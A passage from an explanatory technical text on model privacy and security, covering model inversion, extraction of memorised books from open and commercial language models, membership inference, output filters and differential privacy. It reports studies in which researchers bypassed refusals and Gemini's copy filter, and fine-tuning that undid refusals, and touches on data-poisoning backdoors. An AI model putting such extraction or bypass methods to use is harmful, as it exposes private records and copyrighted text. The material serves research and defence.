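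Those are also the subjects in which an honest customer would have trouble spotting a deliberate error. In the example with one million accounts, 999 honest customers would receive altered answers along with 990 copiers. A customer whose request is blocked at least knows something went wrong and can complain. If the host wrongly flagged the firm with the accounts assistant, the firm might act on a subtly weakened summary of a supplier's finances without learning why it was weak. Altering only the reasoning and not the final answer would do less harm, but some customers use the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer.

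### What honest customers lose

Even a well-designed block can stop legitimate requests. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of cases, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that customers can still pay for legitimate requests that the system blocks. If the rate applies to individual requests, a service with 100 million legitimate requests a day could block up to 100,000 of them. Rate limits can cause more serious harm in emergency dispatch or medical triage, and OWASP accepts that some such systems may need an exemption.

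Blanket restrictions would also affect people who have permission to distil a model. According to CNAS, OpenAI and some other developers offer tools that let business customers create custom models by distillation. These customers' requests could look identical to those of someone copying the model without permission, so the host needs a record of who has permission.

Detection also requires surveillance of customers' traffic. Anthropic runs classifiers and behavioural fingerprinting on its API traffic, which includes any confidential material its customers send. Long investigations give hosts more reason to keep logs. If a label takes 90 days to arrive, as in Lee's simulation, a host that deletes its logs after 30 days can no longer search them for related accounts. But privacy law or a customer's contract may require the host to delete them.

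Stopping copiers also reduces the host's revenue, because copiers pay for their requests and stricter identity checks put off some honest customers. A cloud platform or reseller that earns a share of every sale but did not pay to develop the model has less reason than the developer to turn a large customer away.

Withholding a model's reasoning to make the model harder to copy can also deprive companies that run agents of evidence their own monitors would have used. O'Shei argues that customers pay for the reasoning, need it to trace what an agent did, and often find in it the earliest sign that something is going wrong. OWASP recommends logging an agent's stated plan, where the host makes it available, and comparing it with what the agent does.

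The customer loses less if the reasoning is unreliable, and OWASP warns that a model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer. The host could also run the comparison on the full reasoning and send the customer only the alerts. The customer would then depend on the host to decide which departures from the plan to report.

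## Recovering training data from a model

Some attackers want a model's training data, such as a patient's record or a photograph from a private collection, rather than a copy of its abilities. Model inversion searches for an input that fits a given output. Verbatim extraction gets a language model to repeat text it memorised in training. Membership inference only checks whether a record the attacker already has, or can guess, was in the training data.

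### Working backwards from an answer

A model normally takes an input x and gives each possible output y a probability, p(y | x). In model inversion, the attacker fixes the output and searches for the input:

x* = argmax over x of [ log p(y | x) + λ log p(x) ]

The first term is high when the model gives the chosen output a high probability for that input. The second is a prior, which is high when the input is plausible in itself, for example if it looks like a face. The number λ sets the weight of the prior. With λ = 1, x* is the most probable input given the output, by Bayes' rule.

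Suppose a hospital's model predicts the dose of a drug from a patient's age, weight and variant of a certain gene. An attacker knows one patient's age, weight and dose, and tries each variant in turn:

| Gene variant | Share of the population | Model's probability of this dose | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| B | 30% | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| C | 10% | 0.70 | 0.07 |

The attacker would guess B, with a 58% chance of being right (0.18 out of a total of 0.31). The same calculation would work on a patient whose record was never in the training data, because the model has learned a general link between the gene and the dose. Inversion can therefore expose a private fact about someone without recovering a training record.

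There are too many possible images to try them all, so the attacker uses the gradient to change the pixels step by step, as in an adversarial attack. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) applied this method to face recognition in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. They trained models to recognise 40 people from small black-and-white photographs. Then, using only a person's name and access to a model, they searched for an image that the model would match to that name with high confidence. The resulting images were blurry, but skilled participants could use them to pick the right person from a line-up with up to 95% accuracy.

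The attack worked well partly because each class was a single person, photographed several times in similar poses, so an image typical of the class looked like that person. For a class such as "fraudulent invoice", the search would more likely produce a blend of suspicious features that matched no real invoice. The search can still produce something close to a real record if the class contains very few examples or the model has memorised one of them, but the attacker usually can't confirm the match without the original.

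Fredrikson and colleagues also found a simple defence. When they rounded the model's confidence scores to the nearest 0.1, the version of their attack that had no access to the parameters produced no image. Rounding hides the gradient, as it does when used against adversarial images, but it doesn't remove what the model has learned, so a different kind of search might still succeed.

### Sharper pictures, but of whom?

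Larger neural networks were harder to invert when the attack used a weak prior. A network can assign high confidence to images that look like noise, and a search over raw pixels tends to end at one of them.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020) got much better results in *The Secret Revealer* by using a generative model as the prior. They trained an image generator G on public photographs of other people. It turns a short list of numbers, z, into a realistic face. The attacker then searches over z instead of the pixels:

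z* = argmax over z of [ log p(y | G(z)) + λ log p(z) ]

Every candidate now looks like a face, so the search concentrates on which face the target model links to the name. But the generator also uses patterns from the public photographs to fill in whatever the target model doesn't determine, such as skin texture or the background, so a sharp picture may show the details that identify someone no more accurately than a blurry one. Researchers often check the likeness with a separate face recognition model, which is a better test than sharpness but can also make mistakes.

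### When a language model repeats its training text

A language model's outputs take the same form as its training data, so an attacker may be able to get a memorised passage directly. The standard test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50, which is about 37 words. The chance of an exact match is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

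p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, p is about 0.5%, but at 99% it is about 61%. Ordinary prose has many points where several words would fit, so a high p for a long passage is strong evidence of memorisation.

A model is more likely to memorise a passage that is repeated in its training data, because each copy leads to another training step that raises the probability of the same words. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the amount of extractable text rises consistently with both repetition and model size. It also cites early work in which attackers without access to a model's parameters extracted hundreds of training sequences, some rare and sensitive. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

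A longer prompt can reveal memorised text that a shorter one does not, because it narrows down which passage comes next. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, varied the prompt length from 25 to 800 tokens. Longer prompts made more of each memorised book extractable, but the gains levelled off and some sections were never extracted.

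### How much of a book a model can hold

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They calculated p at every tenth character of each book. The table shows how much of each of two books, as a percentage, lay within at least one 50-token passage above a given probability. All three models in the table were trained on Books3.

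| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, p ≥ 1% | The same book, p ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9 | 43.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The two Llama models are about the same size, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. The book matters even more. Llama 3.1 70B memorised only about 0.6% of random sequences from Books3, yet it memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. An average is therefore a poor guide to the risk to a particular book. Most of the models memorised little of most of the books, even though the researchers deliberately included some popular titles.

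The researchers measured these percentages on many separate passages, prompting the model each time with the real text that came before the passage. They also got Llama 3.1 70B to produce nearly the whole Harry Potter book in order from its first few words. They did this by controlling how the program chose each token, which customers of a hosted model usually can't do.

To check for false positives, they ran the same test on books published after the models were trained. Apart from famous quotations and standard copyright notices, nothing came close to their minimum probability of 0.1%.

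### Memorised, but out of reach

Short matches are much less reliable evidence of memorisation than long ones. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 newer passages that it could not have memorised. The model correctly continued 7.54% of the training passages for 10 tokens, while the false positive rate, measured on the newer passages, was 1.84%. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

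The same comparison can reveal memorised text that almost never appears in an answer. The researchers paired each of several older books with a new one by the same author. For each pair, they set a threshold at the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any passage of the new book, excluding quotations from older works. They counted a passage from the older book as memorised if its probability was above the threshold. The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹.

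If an attacker makes n independent attempts at a passage with probability p, the chance of getting it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of recovering a given piece of training data, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of recovering it at least once. If the chance per attempt is 10⁻²¹, reaching 95% would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 attempts a second.

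By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to recover only 12.3% of the book word for word. The 68.5% figure depends on how well one newer book represents unmemorised prose. At a threshold 100,000 times higher, 55.6% of the book still qualified, so most of the 68.5% was not borderline.

### Books from commercial services

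Commercial services add refusals and filters, but these did not always prevent extraction. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four services in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). The only text they supplied from a book was a short piece of its opening. The table gives their results for the same Harry Potter book, counting only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and appeared in the right order.

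| Model | Had to bypass refusals | Share of book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers chose different settings for each model and reported the runs that recovered the most, so the table doesn't rank the services by risk. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it may have memorised more than it output. Most runs on other books recovered 10% or less, although Claude also produced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. The attack failed at the first step on a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained. The results may not apply to the newer models that have since replaced these four.

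Fine-tuning can also make a model output text that it normally withholds. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three commercial models to expand plot summaries into prose. The models then reproduced passages from books outside the fine-tuning data, including one passage of more than 460 words. Liu and colleagues also report recovering up to 85–90% of some books, but this figure counts every match of five or more words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt.

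Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts that the long passages are genuine but calls the coverage measure invalid. Five-word matches can happen by chance, or because the prompt's summary contained most of the words. A breakdown by Liu and colleagues supports much of this criticism. In tests on authors outside the fine-tuning data, 76.6% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% in runs of 50 or more. There were exceptions, such as *Coraline*, where GPT-4o's runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of the book.

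Famous books are an extreme case because the web contains many copies and quotations of them, and an attacker can easily find their opening lines. A patient's letter may appear in the training data only once, and an outsider wouldn't know how it begins. The letter is probably much harder to extract than *1984*, but a low average extraction rate doesn't prove the letter is safe.

### Was this record in the training data?

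Membership in the training data can itself be private information. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, showing that someone's record was in the data reveals that person's diagnosis.

The simplest test checks whether the model's loss on the record is low, since training lowers the loss on the records it uses. But a standard form letter has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. The likelihood-ratio test deals with this by estimating what the loss would be in each case. The attacker trains many reference models on similar data, about half of them with the record and half without it, and measures each model's loss on the record. The two groups of losses give two bell curves. If the target model's loss is ℓ, the score is:

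Λ = p_in(ℓ) ÷ p_out(ℓ)

Here p_in and p_out are the heights of the two curves at ℓ. Suppose an unusual letter has a mean loss of 2.0 in models trained on it and 2.2 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target's loss is 1.95, the ratio is about 20, which is good evidence of membership. For a form letter with means of 2.00 and 2.01, the same loss and standard deviation would give a ratio of about 1.06, which is almost no evidence.

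Average accuracy is a poor measure of the danger. Suppose two tests are run on 1,000 patients whose records were in the training data and 1,000 whose records were not. The first test flags 600 of the first group and 400 of the second, so it is right about 60% of the patients. The second flags just ten patients, all from the first group, and is right about 50.5%. Yet the second test exposes ten people with near certainty, while the first leaves real doubt about everyone it flags. If patients outside the training data greatly outnumbered those in it, the first test's false flags would also far outnumber its correct ones. Researchers therefore look at the share of patients in the training data that a test catches (the true positive rate) when it wrongly flags very few of the others (a low false positive rate).

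They also report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. The largest experiment of this kind is in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), for which Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. With 128 reference models for each attack and one pass through the training data, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model.

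Training on the same data repeatedly made the attack more successful. Over ten passes, the AUC for one model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. But at very low false positive rates, the attack sometimes identified fewer training examples after later passes than after earlier ones, which the AUC alone would not show.

Even the most confident claims that a record was in the training data were often wrong. In one test, half of all the records were members of the training data, as were 713 of the 1,000 with the highest scores. The researchers couldn't extract any of those 713 with a realistic number of attempts, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 for a 90% chance of success. A record can therefore have a detectable effect on the loss even when the model is unlikely to repeat it.

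Tests that use no reference models need less compute but do worse. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) lists AUCs of about 0.49 to 0.59 for a range of standard tests on fine-tuned models. The best test identified 17.5% of the training examples at a false positive rate of 10%, a rate far too high to justify accusing anyone.

Some older studies reported AUCs around 0.8, but they often used documents written after the model's training as the non-members. Hayes and colleagues point out that such a test may detect differences between old and new text instead of membership. The weak results are reassuring about ordinary pretraining, but testing a much larger model properly would mean training it hundreds of times, which would cost too much. The results also don't rule out a better attack, whereas differential privacy can formally limit how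 well any such attack works.

### What an output filter can block

The obvious inference-time defence is to compare each answer with a store of protected text. The host might store a hash of every 50-token run in a set of books, hash each 50-token run in the model's answer, and stop the answer when a hash matches a stored one. This reliably catches exact copies of text in the store, whatever prompt produced them.

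Changing one word in every 30 would usually defeat that version, because a run of 50 tokens covers about 37 words. A filter that tolerates small differences would catch more but still miss a translation or a thorough paraphrase. This may not matter much for a novel, since the exact wording is a large part of what the publisher wants to protect, but a paraphrase of a medical record can reveal the diagnosis just as clearly as the original.

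A filter that matches shorter runs of tokens would catch smaller copied fragments but also block more text by mistake. OLMo 2 sometimes produced the next ten tokens of Wikipedia passages it had never trained on, so a filter set to ten tokens would block some answers that contain nothing copied from the training data.

Google's Gemini has a filter of this kind. Liu and colleagues found that it sometimes returned an empty answer with the title of a book and the position of the matching text. They infer that Google keeps copies of those books to compare with answers. Ahmed and colleagues encountered the same filter in early tests, found settings that got around it, and then recovered 76.8% of the Harry Potter book.

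A host also needs to know what to protect. It can list well-known novels, but it may not know which of billions of web pages contain a private letter. A firm that rents the model knows even less. A complete list of private records would itself be worth stealing, and hashing would not always make it safe. For example, a thief could hash every ten-digit phone number, since only ten billion are possible, and look for matches.

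Text filters do nothing against inversion or membership inference on a classifier, because those attacks use the model's ordinary scores and don't require it to output a training record. The host can round or withhold the scores, but customers who use them then get less information.

With an open-weight model, an attacker can run the model without a filter, see exact probabilities, use gradients for inversion, and make as many attempts as their hardware allows. Refusals trained into the model also offer little protection. Liu and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 3.1 405B largely withheld memorised books that the base version reproduced in passages of up to 2,680 words, but fine-tuning brought most of the text back. Meta also published the base version, so an attacker could skip the fine-tuning. If a developer later finds a private record in a published model, it can correct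 the next release but cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

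## Differential privacy: what it bounds and what it leaves open

A downloaded model runs without the host's filters, and fine-tuning can undo its refusals. To protect the people in the training set even then, the developer has to limit what the model learns about each of them during training. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the probability of any result, and the limit holds whatever attack someone later tries.

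### The definition

Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues proposed differential privacy in 2006. Let M be a training program that uses random numbers, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. In the form that Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) give in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

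Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here a result is a finished model, and S can be any group of models that share a property. From here on, ε measures the strength of a privacy guarantee, and a smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. For adversarial inputs, ε was the size of a change to an image.

Suppose S contains every model that gives a certain patient's letter an unusually low loss. If training without the letter would produce such a model 1% of the time, then at ε = 2 training with the letter can produce one at most 7.4% of the time, because e² ≈ 7.39. The bound also holds with the two datasets swapped, so including the letter can't make any result less likely by more than the same factor.

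The δ is an allowance for results that break this ratio, and it has to be tiny. A program that picked one of a million records at random and published it in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001.

Near and Darais (2023), in the draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, explain that under differential privacy, any harm that follows from an analysis could have happened even if you had kept your data out of it. Some unpleasant inferences are still possible. The attacker who worked out a patient's gene variant from a drug dose relied on a general link between the two, which a differentially private model can still learn from other patients.

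### A limit on membership inference

A membership test examines a model and decides whether a certain letter was in its training data. Let S be the set of models for which the test answers yes. Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the test's true positive rate, Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is its false positive rate, and the definition becomes:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

At ε = 2, with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, the true positive rate can't exceed 0.74%. The test would catch about seven in every 1,000 members while wrongly flagging one in every 1,000 non-members. The limit loosens quickly as ε grows:

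| ε | e^ε | Highest true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.74% |
| 5 | 148 | 14.8% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, the formula gives 298%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%. The 99.97% comes from applying the definition to the test's negative results instead, and it is hardly more useful.

The bound also rules out tests whose success barely shows in average accuracy, such as the one that flagged ten of 1,000 patients and nobody else. If a test's false positive rate is really zero, its true positive rate can be at most δ.

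The bound also means that a positive test result can multiply an attacker's odds by at most e^ε, again assuming δ is negligible. At ε = 2, an attacker who gave a patient an even chance of being in the data could become at most 88% sure. An attacker who started at 1 in 1,000 could reach only about 0.7%.

### Clipping the gradients and adding noise

Abadi, Chu and colleagues set out the standard training method in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). It changes ordinary gradient descent so that no record can push the parameters far, then hides the push that remains under random noise. One training step goes as follows:

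1. The program builds a batch by including each record with the same small probability.
2. It calculates a separate gradient gᵢ for each record in the batch. Ordinary training needs only their average.
3. It shortens any gradient longer than a set length C, called the clipping norm, by multiplying it by min(1, C ÷ ‖gᵢ‖).
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divides by the batch size B. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
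5. It uses the result to adjust the parameters, and adds the step to a running account of the privacy loss.

In a batch of 1,000 letters with C = 1 and σ = 1, one very unusual letter might have a gradient of length 40, which the program cuts to 1. Including that letter can therefore change the sum by at most 1 and the average by at most 1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.001. The noise in each coordinate of the average also has a standard deviation of 0.001. Someone who saw only this noisy average, and knew every other letter in the batch, could detect that the letter was included about 1.8% of the time at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

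The model can still learn what the letters have in common. If all 1,000 gradients point the same way, their average can have a length of up to 1, which is a thousand times the noise in that direction. But the noise affects every parameter. In a model with a billion parameters, its total length would be about 0.001 × √1,000,000,000 ≈ 32, against a maximum of 1 for the average gradient. The noise points in a new random direction at each step, so much of it cancels over time, but training goes much better with enormous batches. With 500,000 letters per batch and the same settings, the total length of the noise would fall to about 0.06.

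Each step reveals a little more, so if the unusual letter were in every batch, an observer who saw 100 noisy averages could identify it almost every time. Choosing batches at random makes this much harder, because most batches don't contain the letter and the observer doesn't know which ones do. A calculation called privacy accounting turns the noise multiplier, the sampling probability and the number of steps into a final ε for a chosen δ.

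The developer uses the whole privacy budget during training. Customers' questions don't use any more of it, however many they send, because each answer depends on the private records only through the finished model.

### What counts as one record

A differential privacy guarantee protects whatever the developer treats as a single record, and it is not obvious what should count as a record in text. Google's VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters, has a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) defines the protected unit as a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document fills several sequences, and several short documents can share one sequence.

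The developers also sampled some documents more than once. For most sources, they sampled each document fewer than three times, but the maximum was seven. Each repeated sequence counts as a separate unit under the guarantee.

Repetition weakens the guarantee quickly. Each added sequence can multiply the probability of a result by up to e^ε, so the guarantee for k sequences together is only kε. At ε = 2, a private letter that appears in one sequence has a multiplier of 7.4. If the same letter appears in seven sequences, ε rises to 14 and the multiplier to about 1.2 million, which is useless as protection.

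Sinha and McKenna (2025), in Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, say informally that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model generally will. "Essentially" overstates a guarantee that allows a sevenfold difference. The claim about repeated facts is right, and it applies to a phone number on 300 web pages as much as to the capital of France.

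They add that protecting each user would be a better choice where the developer knows which data belongs to whom. A hospital knows this, so it could clip the combined contribution of a patient's letters. A developer that trains on web crawls usually can't tell how many pages mention the same person.

### What VaultGemma gave up

Google trained VaultGemma on the same 13-trillion-token dataset as Gemma 2 27B, a much larger model. Training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences. Counting repeats, VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly 200 times as many as Souly and colleagues used for their 13-billion-parameter model.

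Sinha and colleagues ran the standard 50-token memorisation test on about a million samples of training text. They found no matches, even when they allowed small differences. Every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had produced some.

Training with differential privacy made the model much less capable. The table compares it with an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and with GPT-2, from 2019. The scores are percentages.

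| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google compares VaultGemma's usefulness to that of a non-private model from about five years earlier. That slightly overstates its performance on HellaSwag, where GPT-2 scored nearly nine points higher. VaultGemma is based on an older design than Gemma 3, so privacy may not account for the whole gap between them.

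The loss of knowledge follows directly from the guarantee, because the training program cannot distinguish a secret from a rare but useful fact. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check each claim against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although Wikipedia didn't have those articles when OpenAI trained the model.

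When these models missed a fact in training, they tended to generate false content rather than omit the fact. Noise spreads a model's probability over more possible next words, and some of those words are wrong. In a medical assistant, the result could be a confident false statement about a rare drug interaction.

The researchers also trained GPT-2 on invented facts of the form "the capital of X is Y". Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of them. These thresholds give a sense of how much repetition a private model can need, but they don't carry over to other settings because the experiment was small and artificial. VaultGemma clearly learned some facts at ε = 2 with far more data and much larger batches.

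### After VaultGemma

By late 2026, no developer appears to have released a language model larger than VaultGemma that was pretrained from scratch with differential privacy. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software Google used to train VaultGemma, still gives that model as its pretraining example. Ramesh and colleagues still used it to represent private pretraining in September.

Progress has come in fine-tuning instead. *JAX-Privacy* reports that Google has used the software it describes internally to fine-tune models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines. Sinha's (2026) conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, presented a way for companies to fine-tune Gemma models on their own data with differential privacy.

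Differential privacy reduces performance less in fine-tuning than in training from scratch, because the model has already learned the language and most of its facts. In another test by Ramesh and colleagues, private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what a model had learned in pretraining, but it did interfere with learning anything new. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from before 2022, on articles that included recent AI topics. With ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7% of its claims on those topics were accurate. With private fine-tuning at ε = 8, 31.6% were accurate, slightly below the 32.9% for the original model, which had not been trained on the articles.

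When only fine-tuning is differentially private, the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Sinha and colleagues warn that the model may have memorised personal information in pretraining, so calling it "private" can create a false sense of security.

### Testing the guarantee with attacks

A proof sets a ceiling on leakage, and an audit tries to find out how much there really is. Rearranging the membership bound gives the smallest ε that fits a successful attack:

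ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) ÷ false positive rate)

Suppose a supplier claims ε = 2, but an auditor's test identifies 5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The true ε must be at least ln(50), or about 3.9, so the claim is wrong, perhaps because of a bug in the training code. The auditor needs many thousands of non-members to measure such a low false positive rate reliably, because with only 1,000 the rate would depend on a single false alarm.

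An auditor learns much less from a failed attack than from a successful one, since a better attack might succeed. Measured leakage should usually be well below the proven bound anyway, because the standard proof allows for an attacker who sees every noisy update and knows every training record except the one being attacked, whereas a customer sees only the finished model's answers.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether an attacker could extract secrets word for word. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, each between 1 and 50 times. They fine-tuned four small models in three ways: normally, with clipping but no noise, and with differential privacy at ε = 5. They then prompted the models with the text that came before each planted item. The accuracy columns in the table show how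 often the models correctly decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Model | Copies needed to extract half the secrets, ordinary training | The same, clipping only | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
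| VaultGemma-1B | Over 50 | Over 50 | 54.1% | 32.4% |

With differential privacy, the researchers extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts across the four models and three training runs of each. Taking ten random samples per secret also extracted nothing. Clipping alone was unreliable. It delayed extraction in LLaMA, but in Gemma-3-1B it raised the share of secrets extracted at 50 copies from 61.7% to 83.3%.

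At 50 copies, the noise evidently gave far more protection than the proof guarantees, at least against these attacks. The guarantee covers one copy, and for 50 copies it weakens to ε = 250, which is too weak to ensure any protection. Some of the protection may reflect how little the private models learned, because VaultGemma's 32.4% is what guessing among three answers would give. But Gemma-2-2B kept most of its accuracy and also leaked nothing.

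VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee covers only its pretraining data. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model leaked 45.8% of the secrets that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data.

Marek and colleagues tested membership inference instead. They adapted Pythia 1B to several datasets and measured the AUC of a strong attack. When the new data resembled the pretraining data, the average AUC was 1.00 without differential privacy, 0.78 at ε = 8 and 0.64 at ε = 0.1. For dissimilar data it was 0.98, 0.73 and 0.61. At the same ε, measured leakage was therefore higher for data that resembled the pretraining data, even if none of it had been in the pretraining set.

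When δ is negligible, the proof's membership bound limits the average AUC to e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε). At ε = 8 the limit is 0.9997, far above the measured averages, although the attack reached 0.98 in one setting. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 0.525, but the measured averages were higher, and the attack reached 0.80 in one setting.

A correctly trained model can't leak more than the proven bound, so something else probably raised the scores. The two groups of records may have differed, the attack may have done well by chance in particular training runs, or the training code may have had a fault. A simpler attack, which compared each adapted model with the original Pythia, scored about 0.51 at ε = 0.1. An audit result above the bound is a reason to check both the audit and the training code.

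### Checking a supplier's claim

A customer who buys a "differentially private" model will rarely have the means to run such an audit. NIST's final guidance on evaluating these claims, published in March 2025, gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody in a database can be re-identified, which no ε above zero can guarantee. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the guidance, said there is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness, and that an organisation has to decide each time.

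The final *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) organises the factors to check as a pyramid and lists common "privacy hazards". According to the 2023 draft, ε alone isn't enough to compare two products, because their guarantees may have different values of δ or protect different units.

One supplier might offer a hospital ε = 2 for each letter, and another ε = 4 for each patient. For a patient with 20 letters, the first supplier's guarantee weakens to ε = 40, so the second offer is far better even though its stated ε is higher.

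Near and Darais also compare writing this kind of software to implementing cryptography, which is easy to get wrong, and recommend using existing libraries. They point out that a breach of the raw data nullifies the guarantee. If someone steals the letters from the hospital's storage, the noise added during the model's training does not protect them.

### A private model is as easy to copy

Differential privacy limits what a model learns from any one record, but an ability such as solving statistics problems comes from thousands of records. Without any one of them, the model would solve the problems about as well. A rival can therefore distil a differentially private model as it would any other, although the copy will be no better than the original, including where the noise added for privacy has weakened it.

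Differential privacy doesn't stop a rival from copying a model, but the copy inherits the privacy guarantee. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients' letters with ε = 2, and a rival trains a student model on the answers of this teacher model. Any property the student might have corresponds to a set of possible teachers that would lead to it, and the definition of differential privacy already limits how much one patient's letter can change the probability of that set. The student therefore also has ε = 2 for the hospital's letters, as long as the rival doesn't get information about them from anywhere else.

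One of the two standard methods of private machine learning relies on distillation, done with the owner's permission. In Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, which Marek and colleagues describe alongside private gradient descent, a developer trains several teacher models on private data and uses their combined, noisy answers to train a student model for public use.

Noise added during training also does not hide the parameters. They are fixed once training ends, so the equations that recover a logistic regression from d + 1 queries work as well as they would without the noise.

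### Poison in more than a few records

Differential privacy offers a defence against poisoning when the attack is very small. Because one record can hardly change the result, a single poisoned record can hardly plant a backdoor, whatever it contains.

Suppose clean training would produce a certain backdoor by accident one time in a million. At ε = 2 with a negligible δ, one poisoned record can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million, and three can raise it to at most about 400 in a million. The limit is about 16% for six records and above 100% for seven, so with seven the guarantee no longer limits the chance of the backdoor.

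For the 250 documents that were enough in the gibberish experiment, the multiplier is:

e^(250 × 2) = e^500 ≈ 10²¹⁷

To keep the multiplier for 250 records at 2, the developer would need:

ε = ln(2) ÷ 250 ≈ 0.0028

That is about 720 times smaller than VaultGemma's ε, which already substantially reduced the model's knowledge. It would have to be smaller still when counting by sequence, because the 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, enough to fill more than 400 of VaultGemma's 1,024-token units.

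An attack may fail even when the privacy guarantee is too weak to be useful. Clipping still limits how far each poisoned document can push the parameters, and the noise masks part of that push. Noor and colleagues could not extract secrets that appeared 50 times at ε = 5, where the proof also gave no useful bound. It is reasonable to expect private training to make some backdoors harder to plant. But a secret such as a phone number is in the data by accident, whereas an attacker can choose the wording of the poison, make hundreds of documents push in the same direction, and add more if the first attempt fails.

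## Combining platform controls with model-level governance

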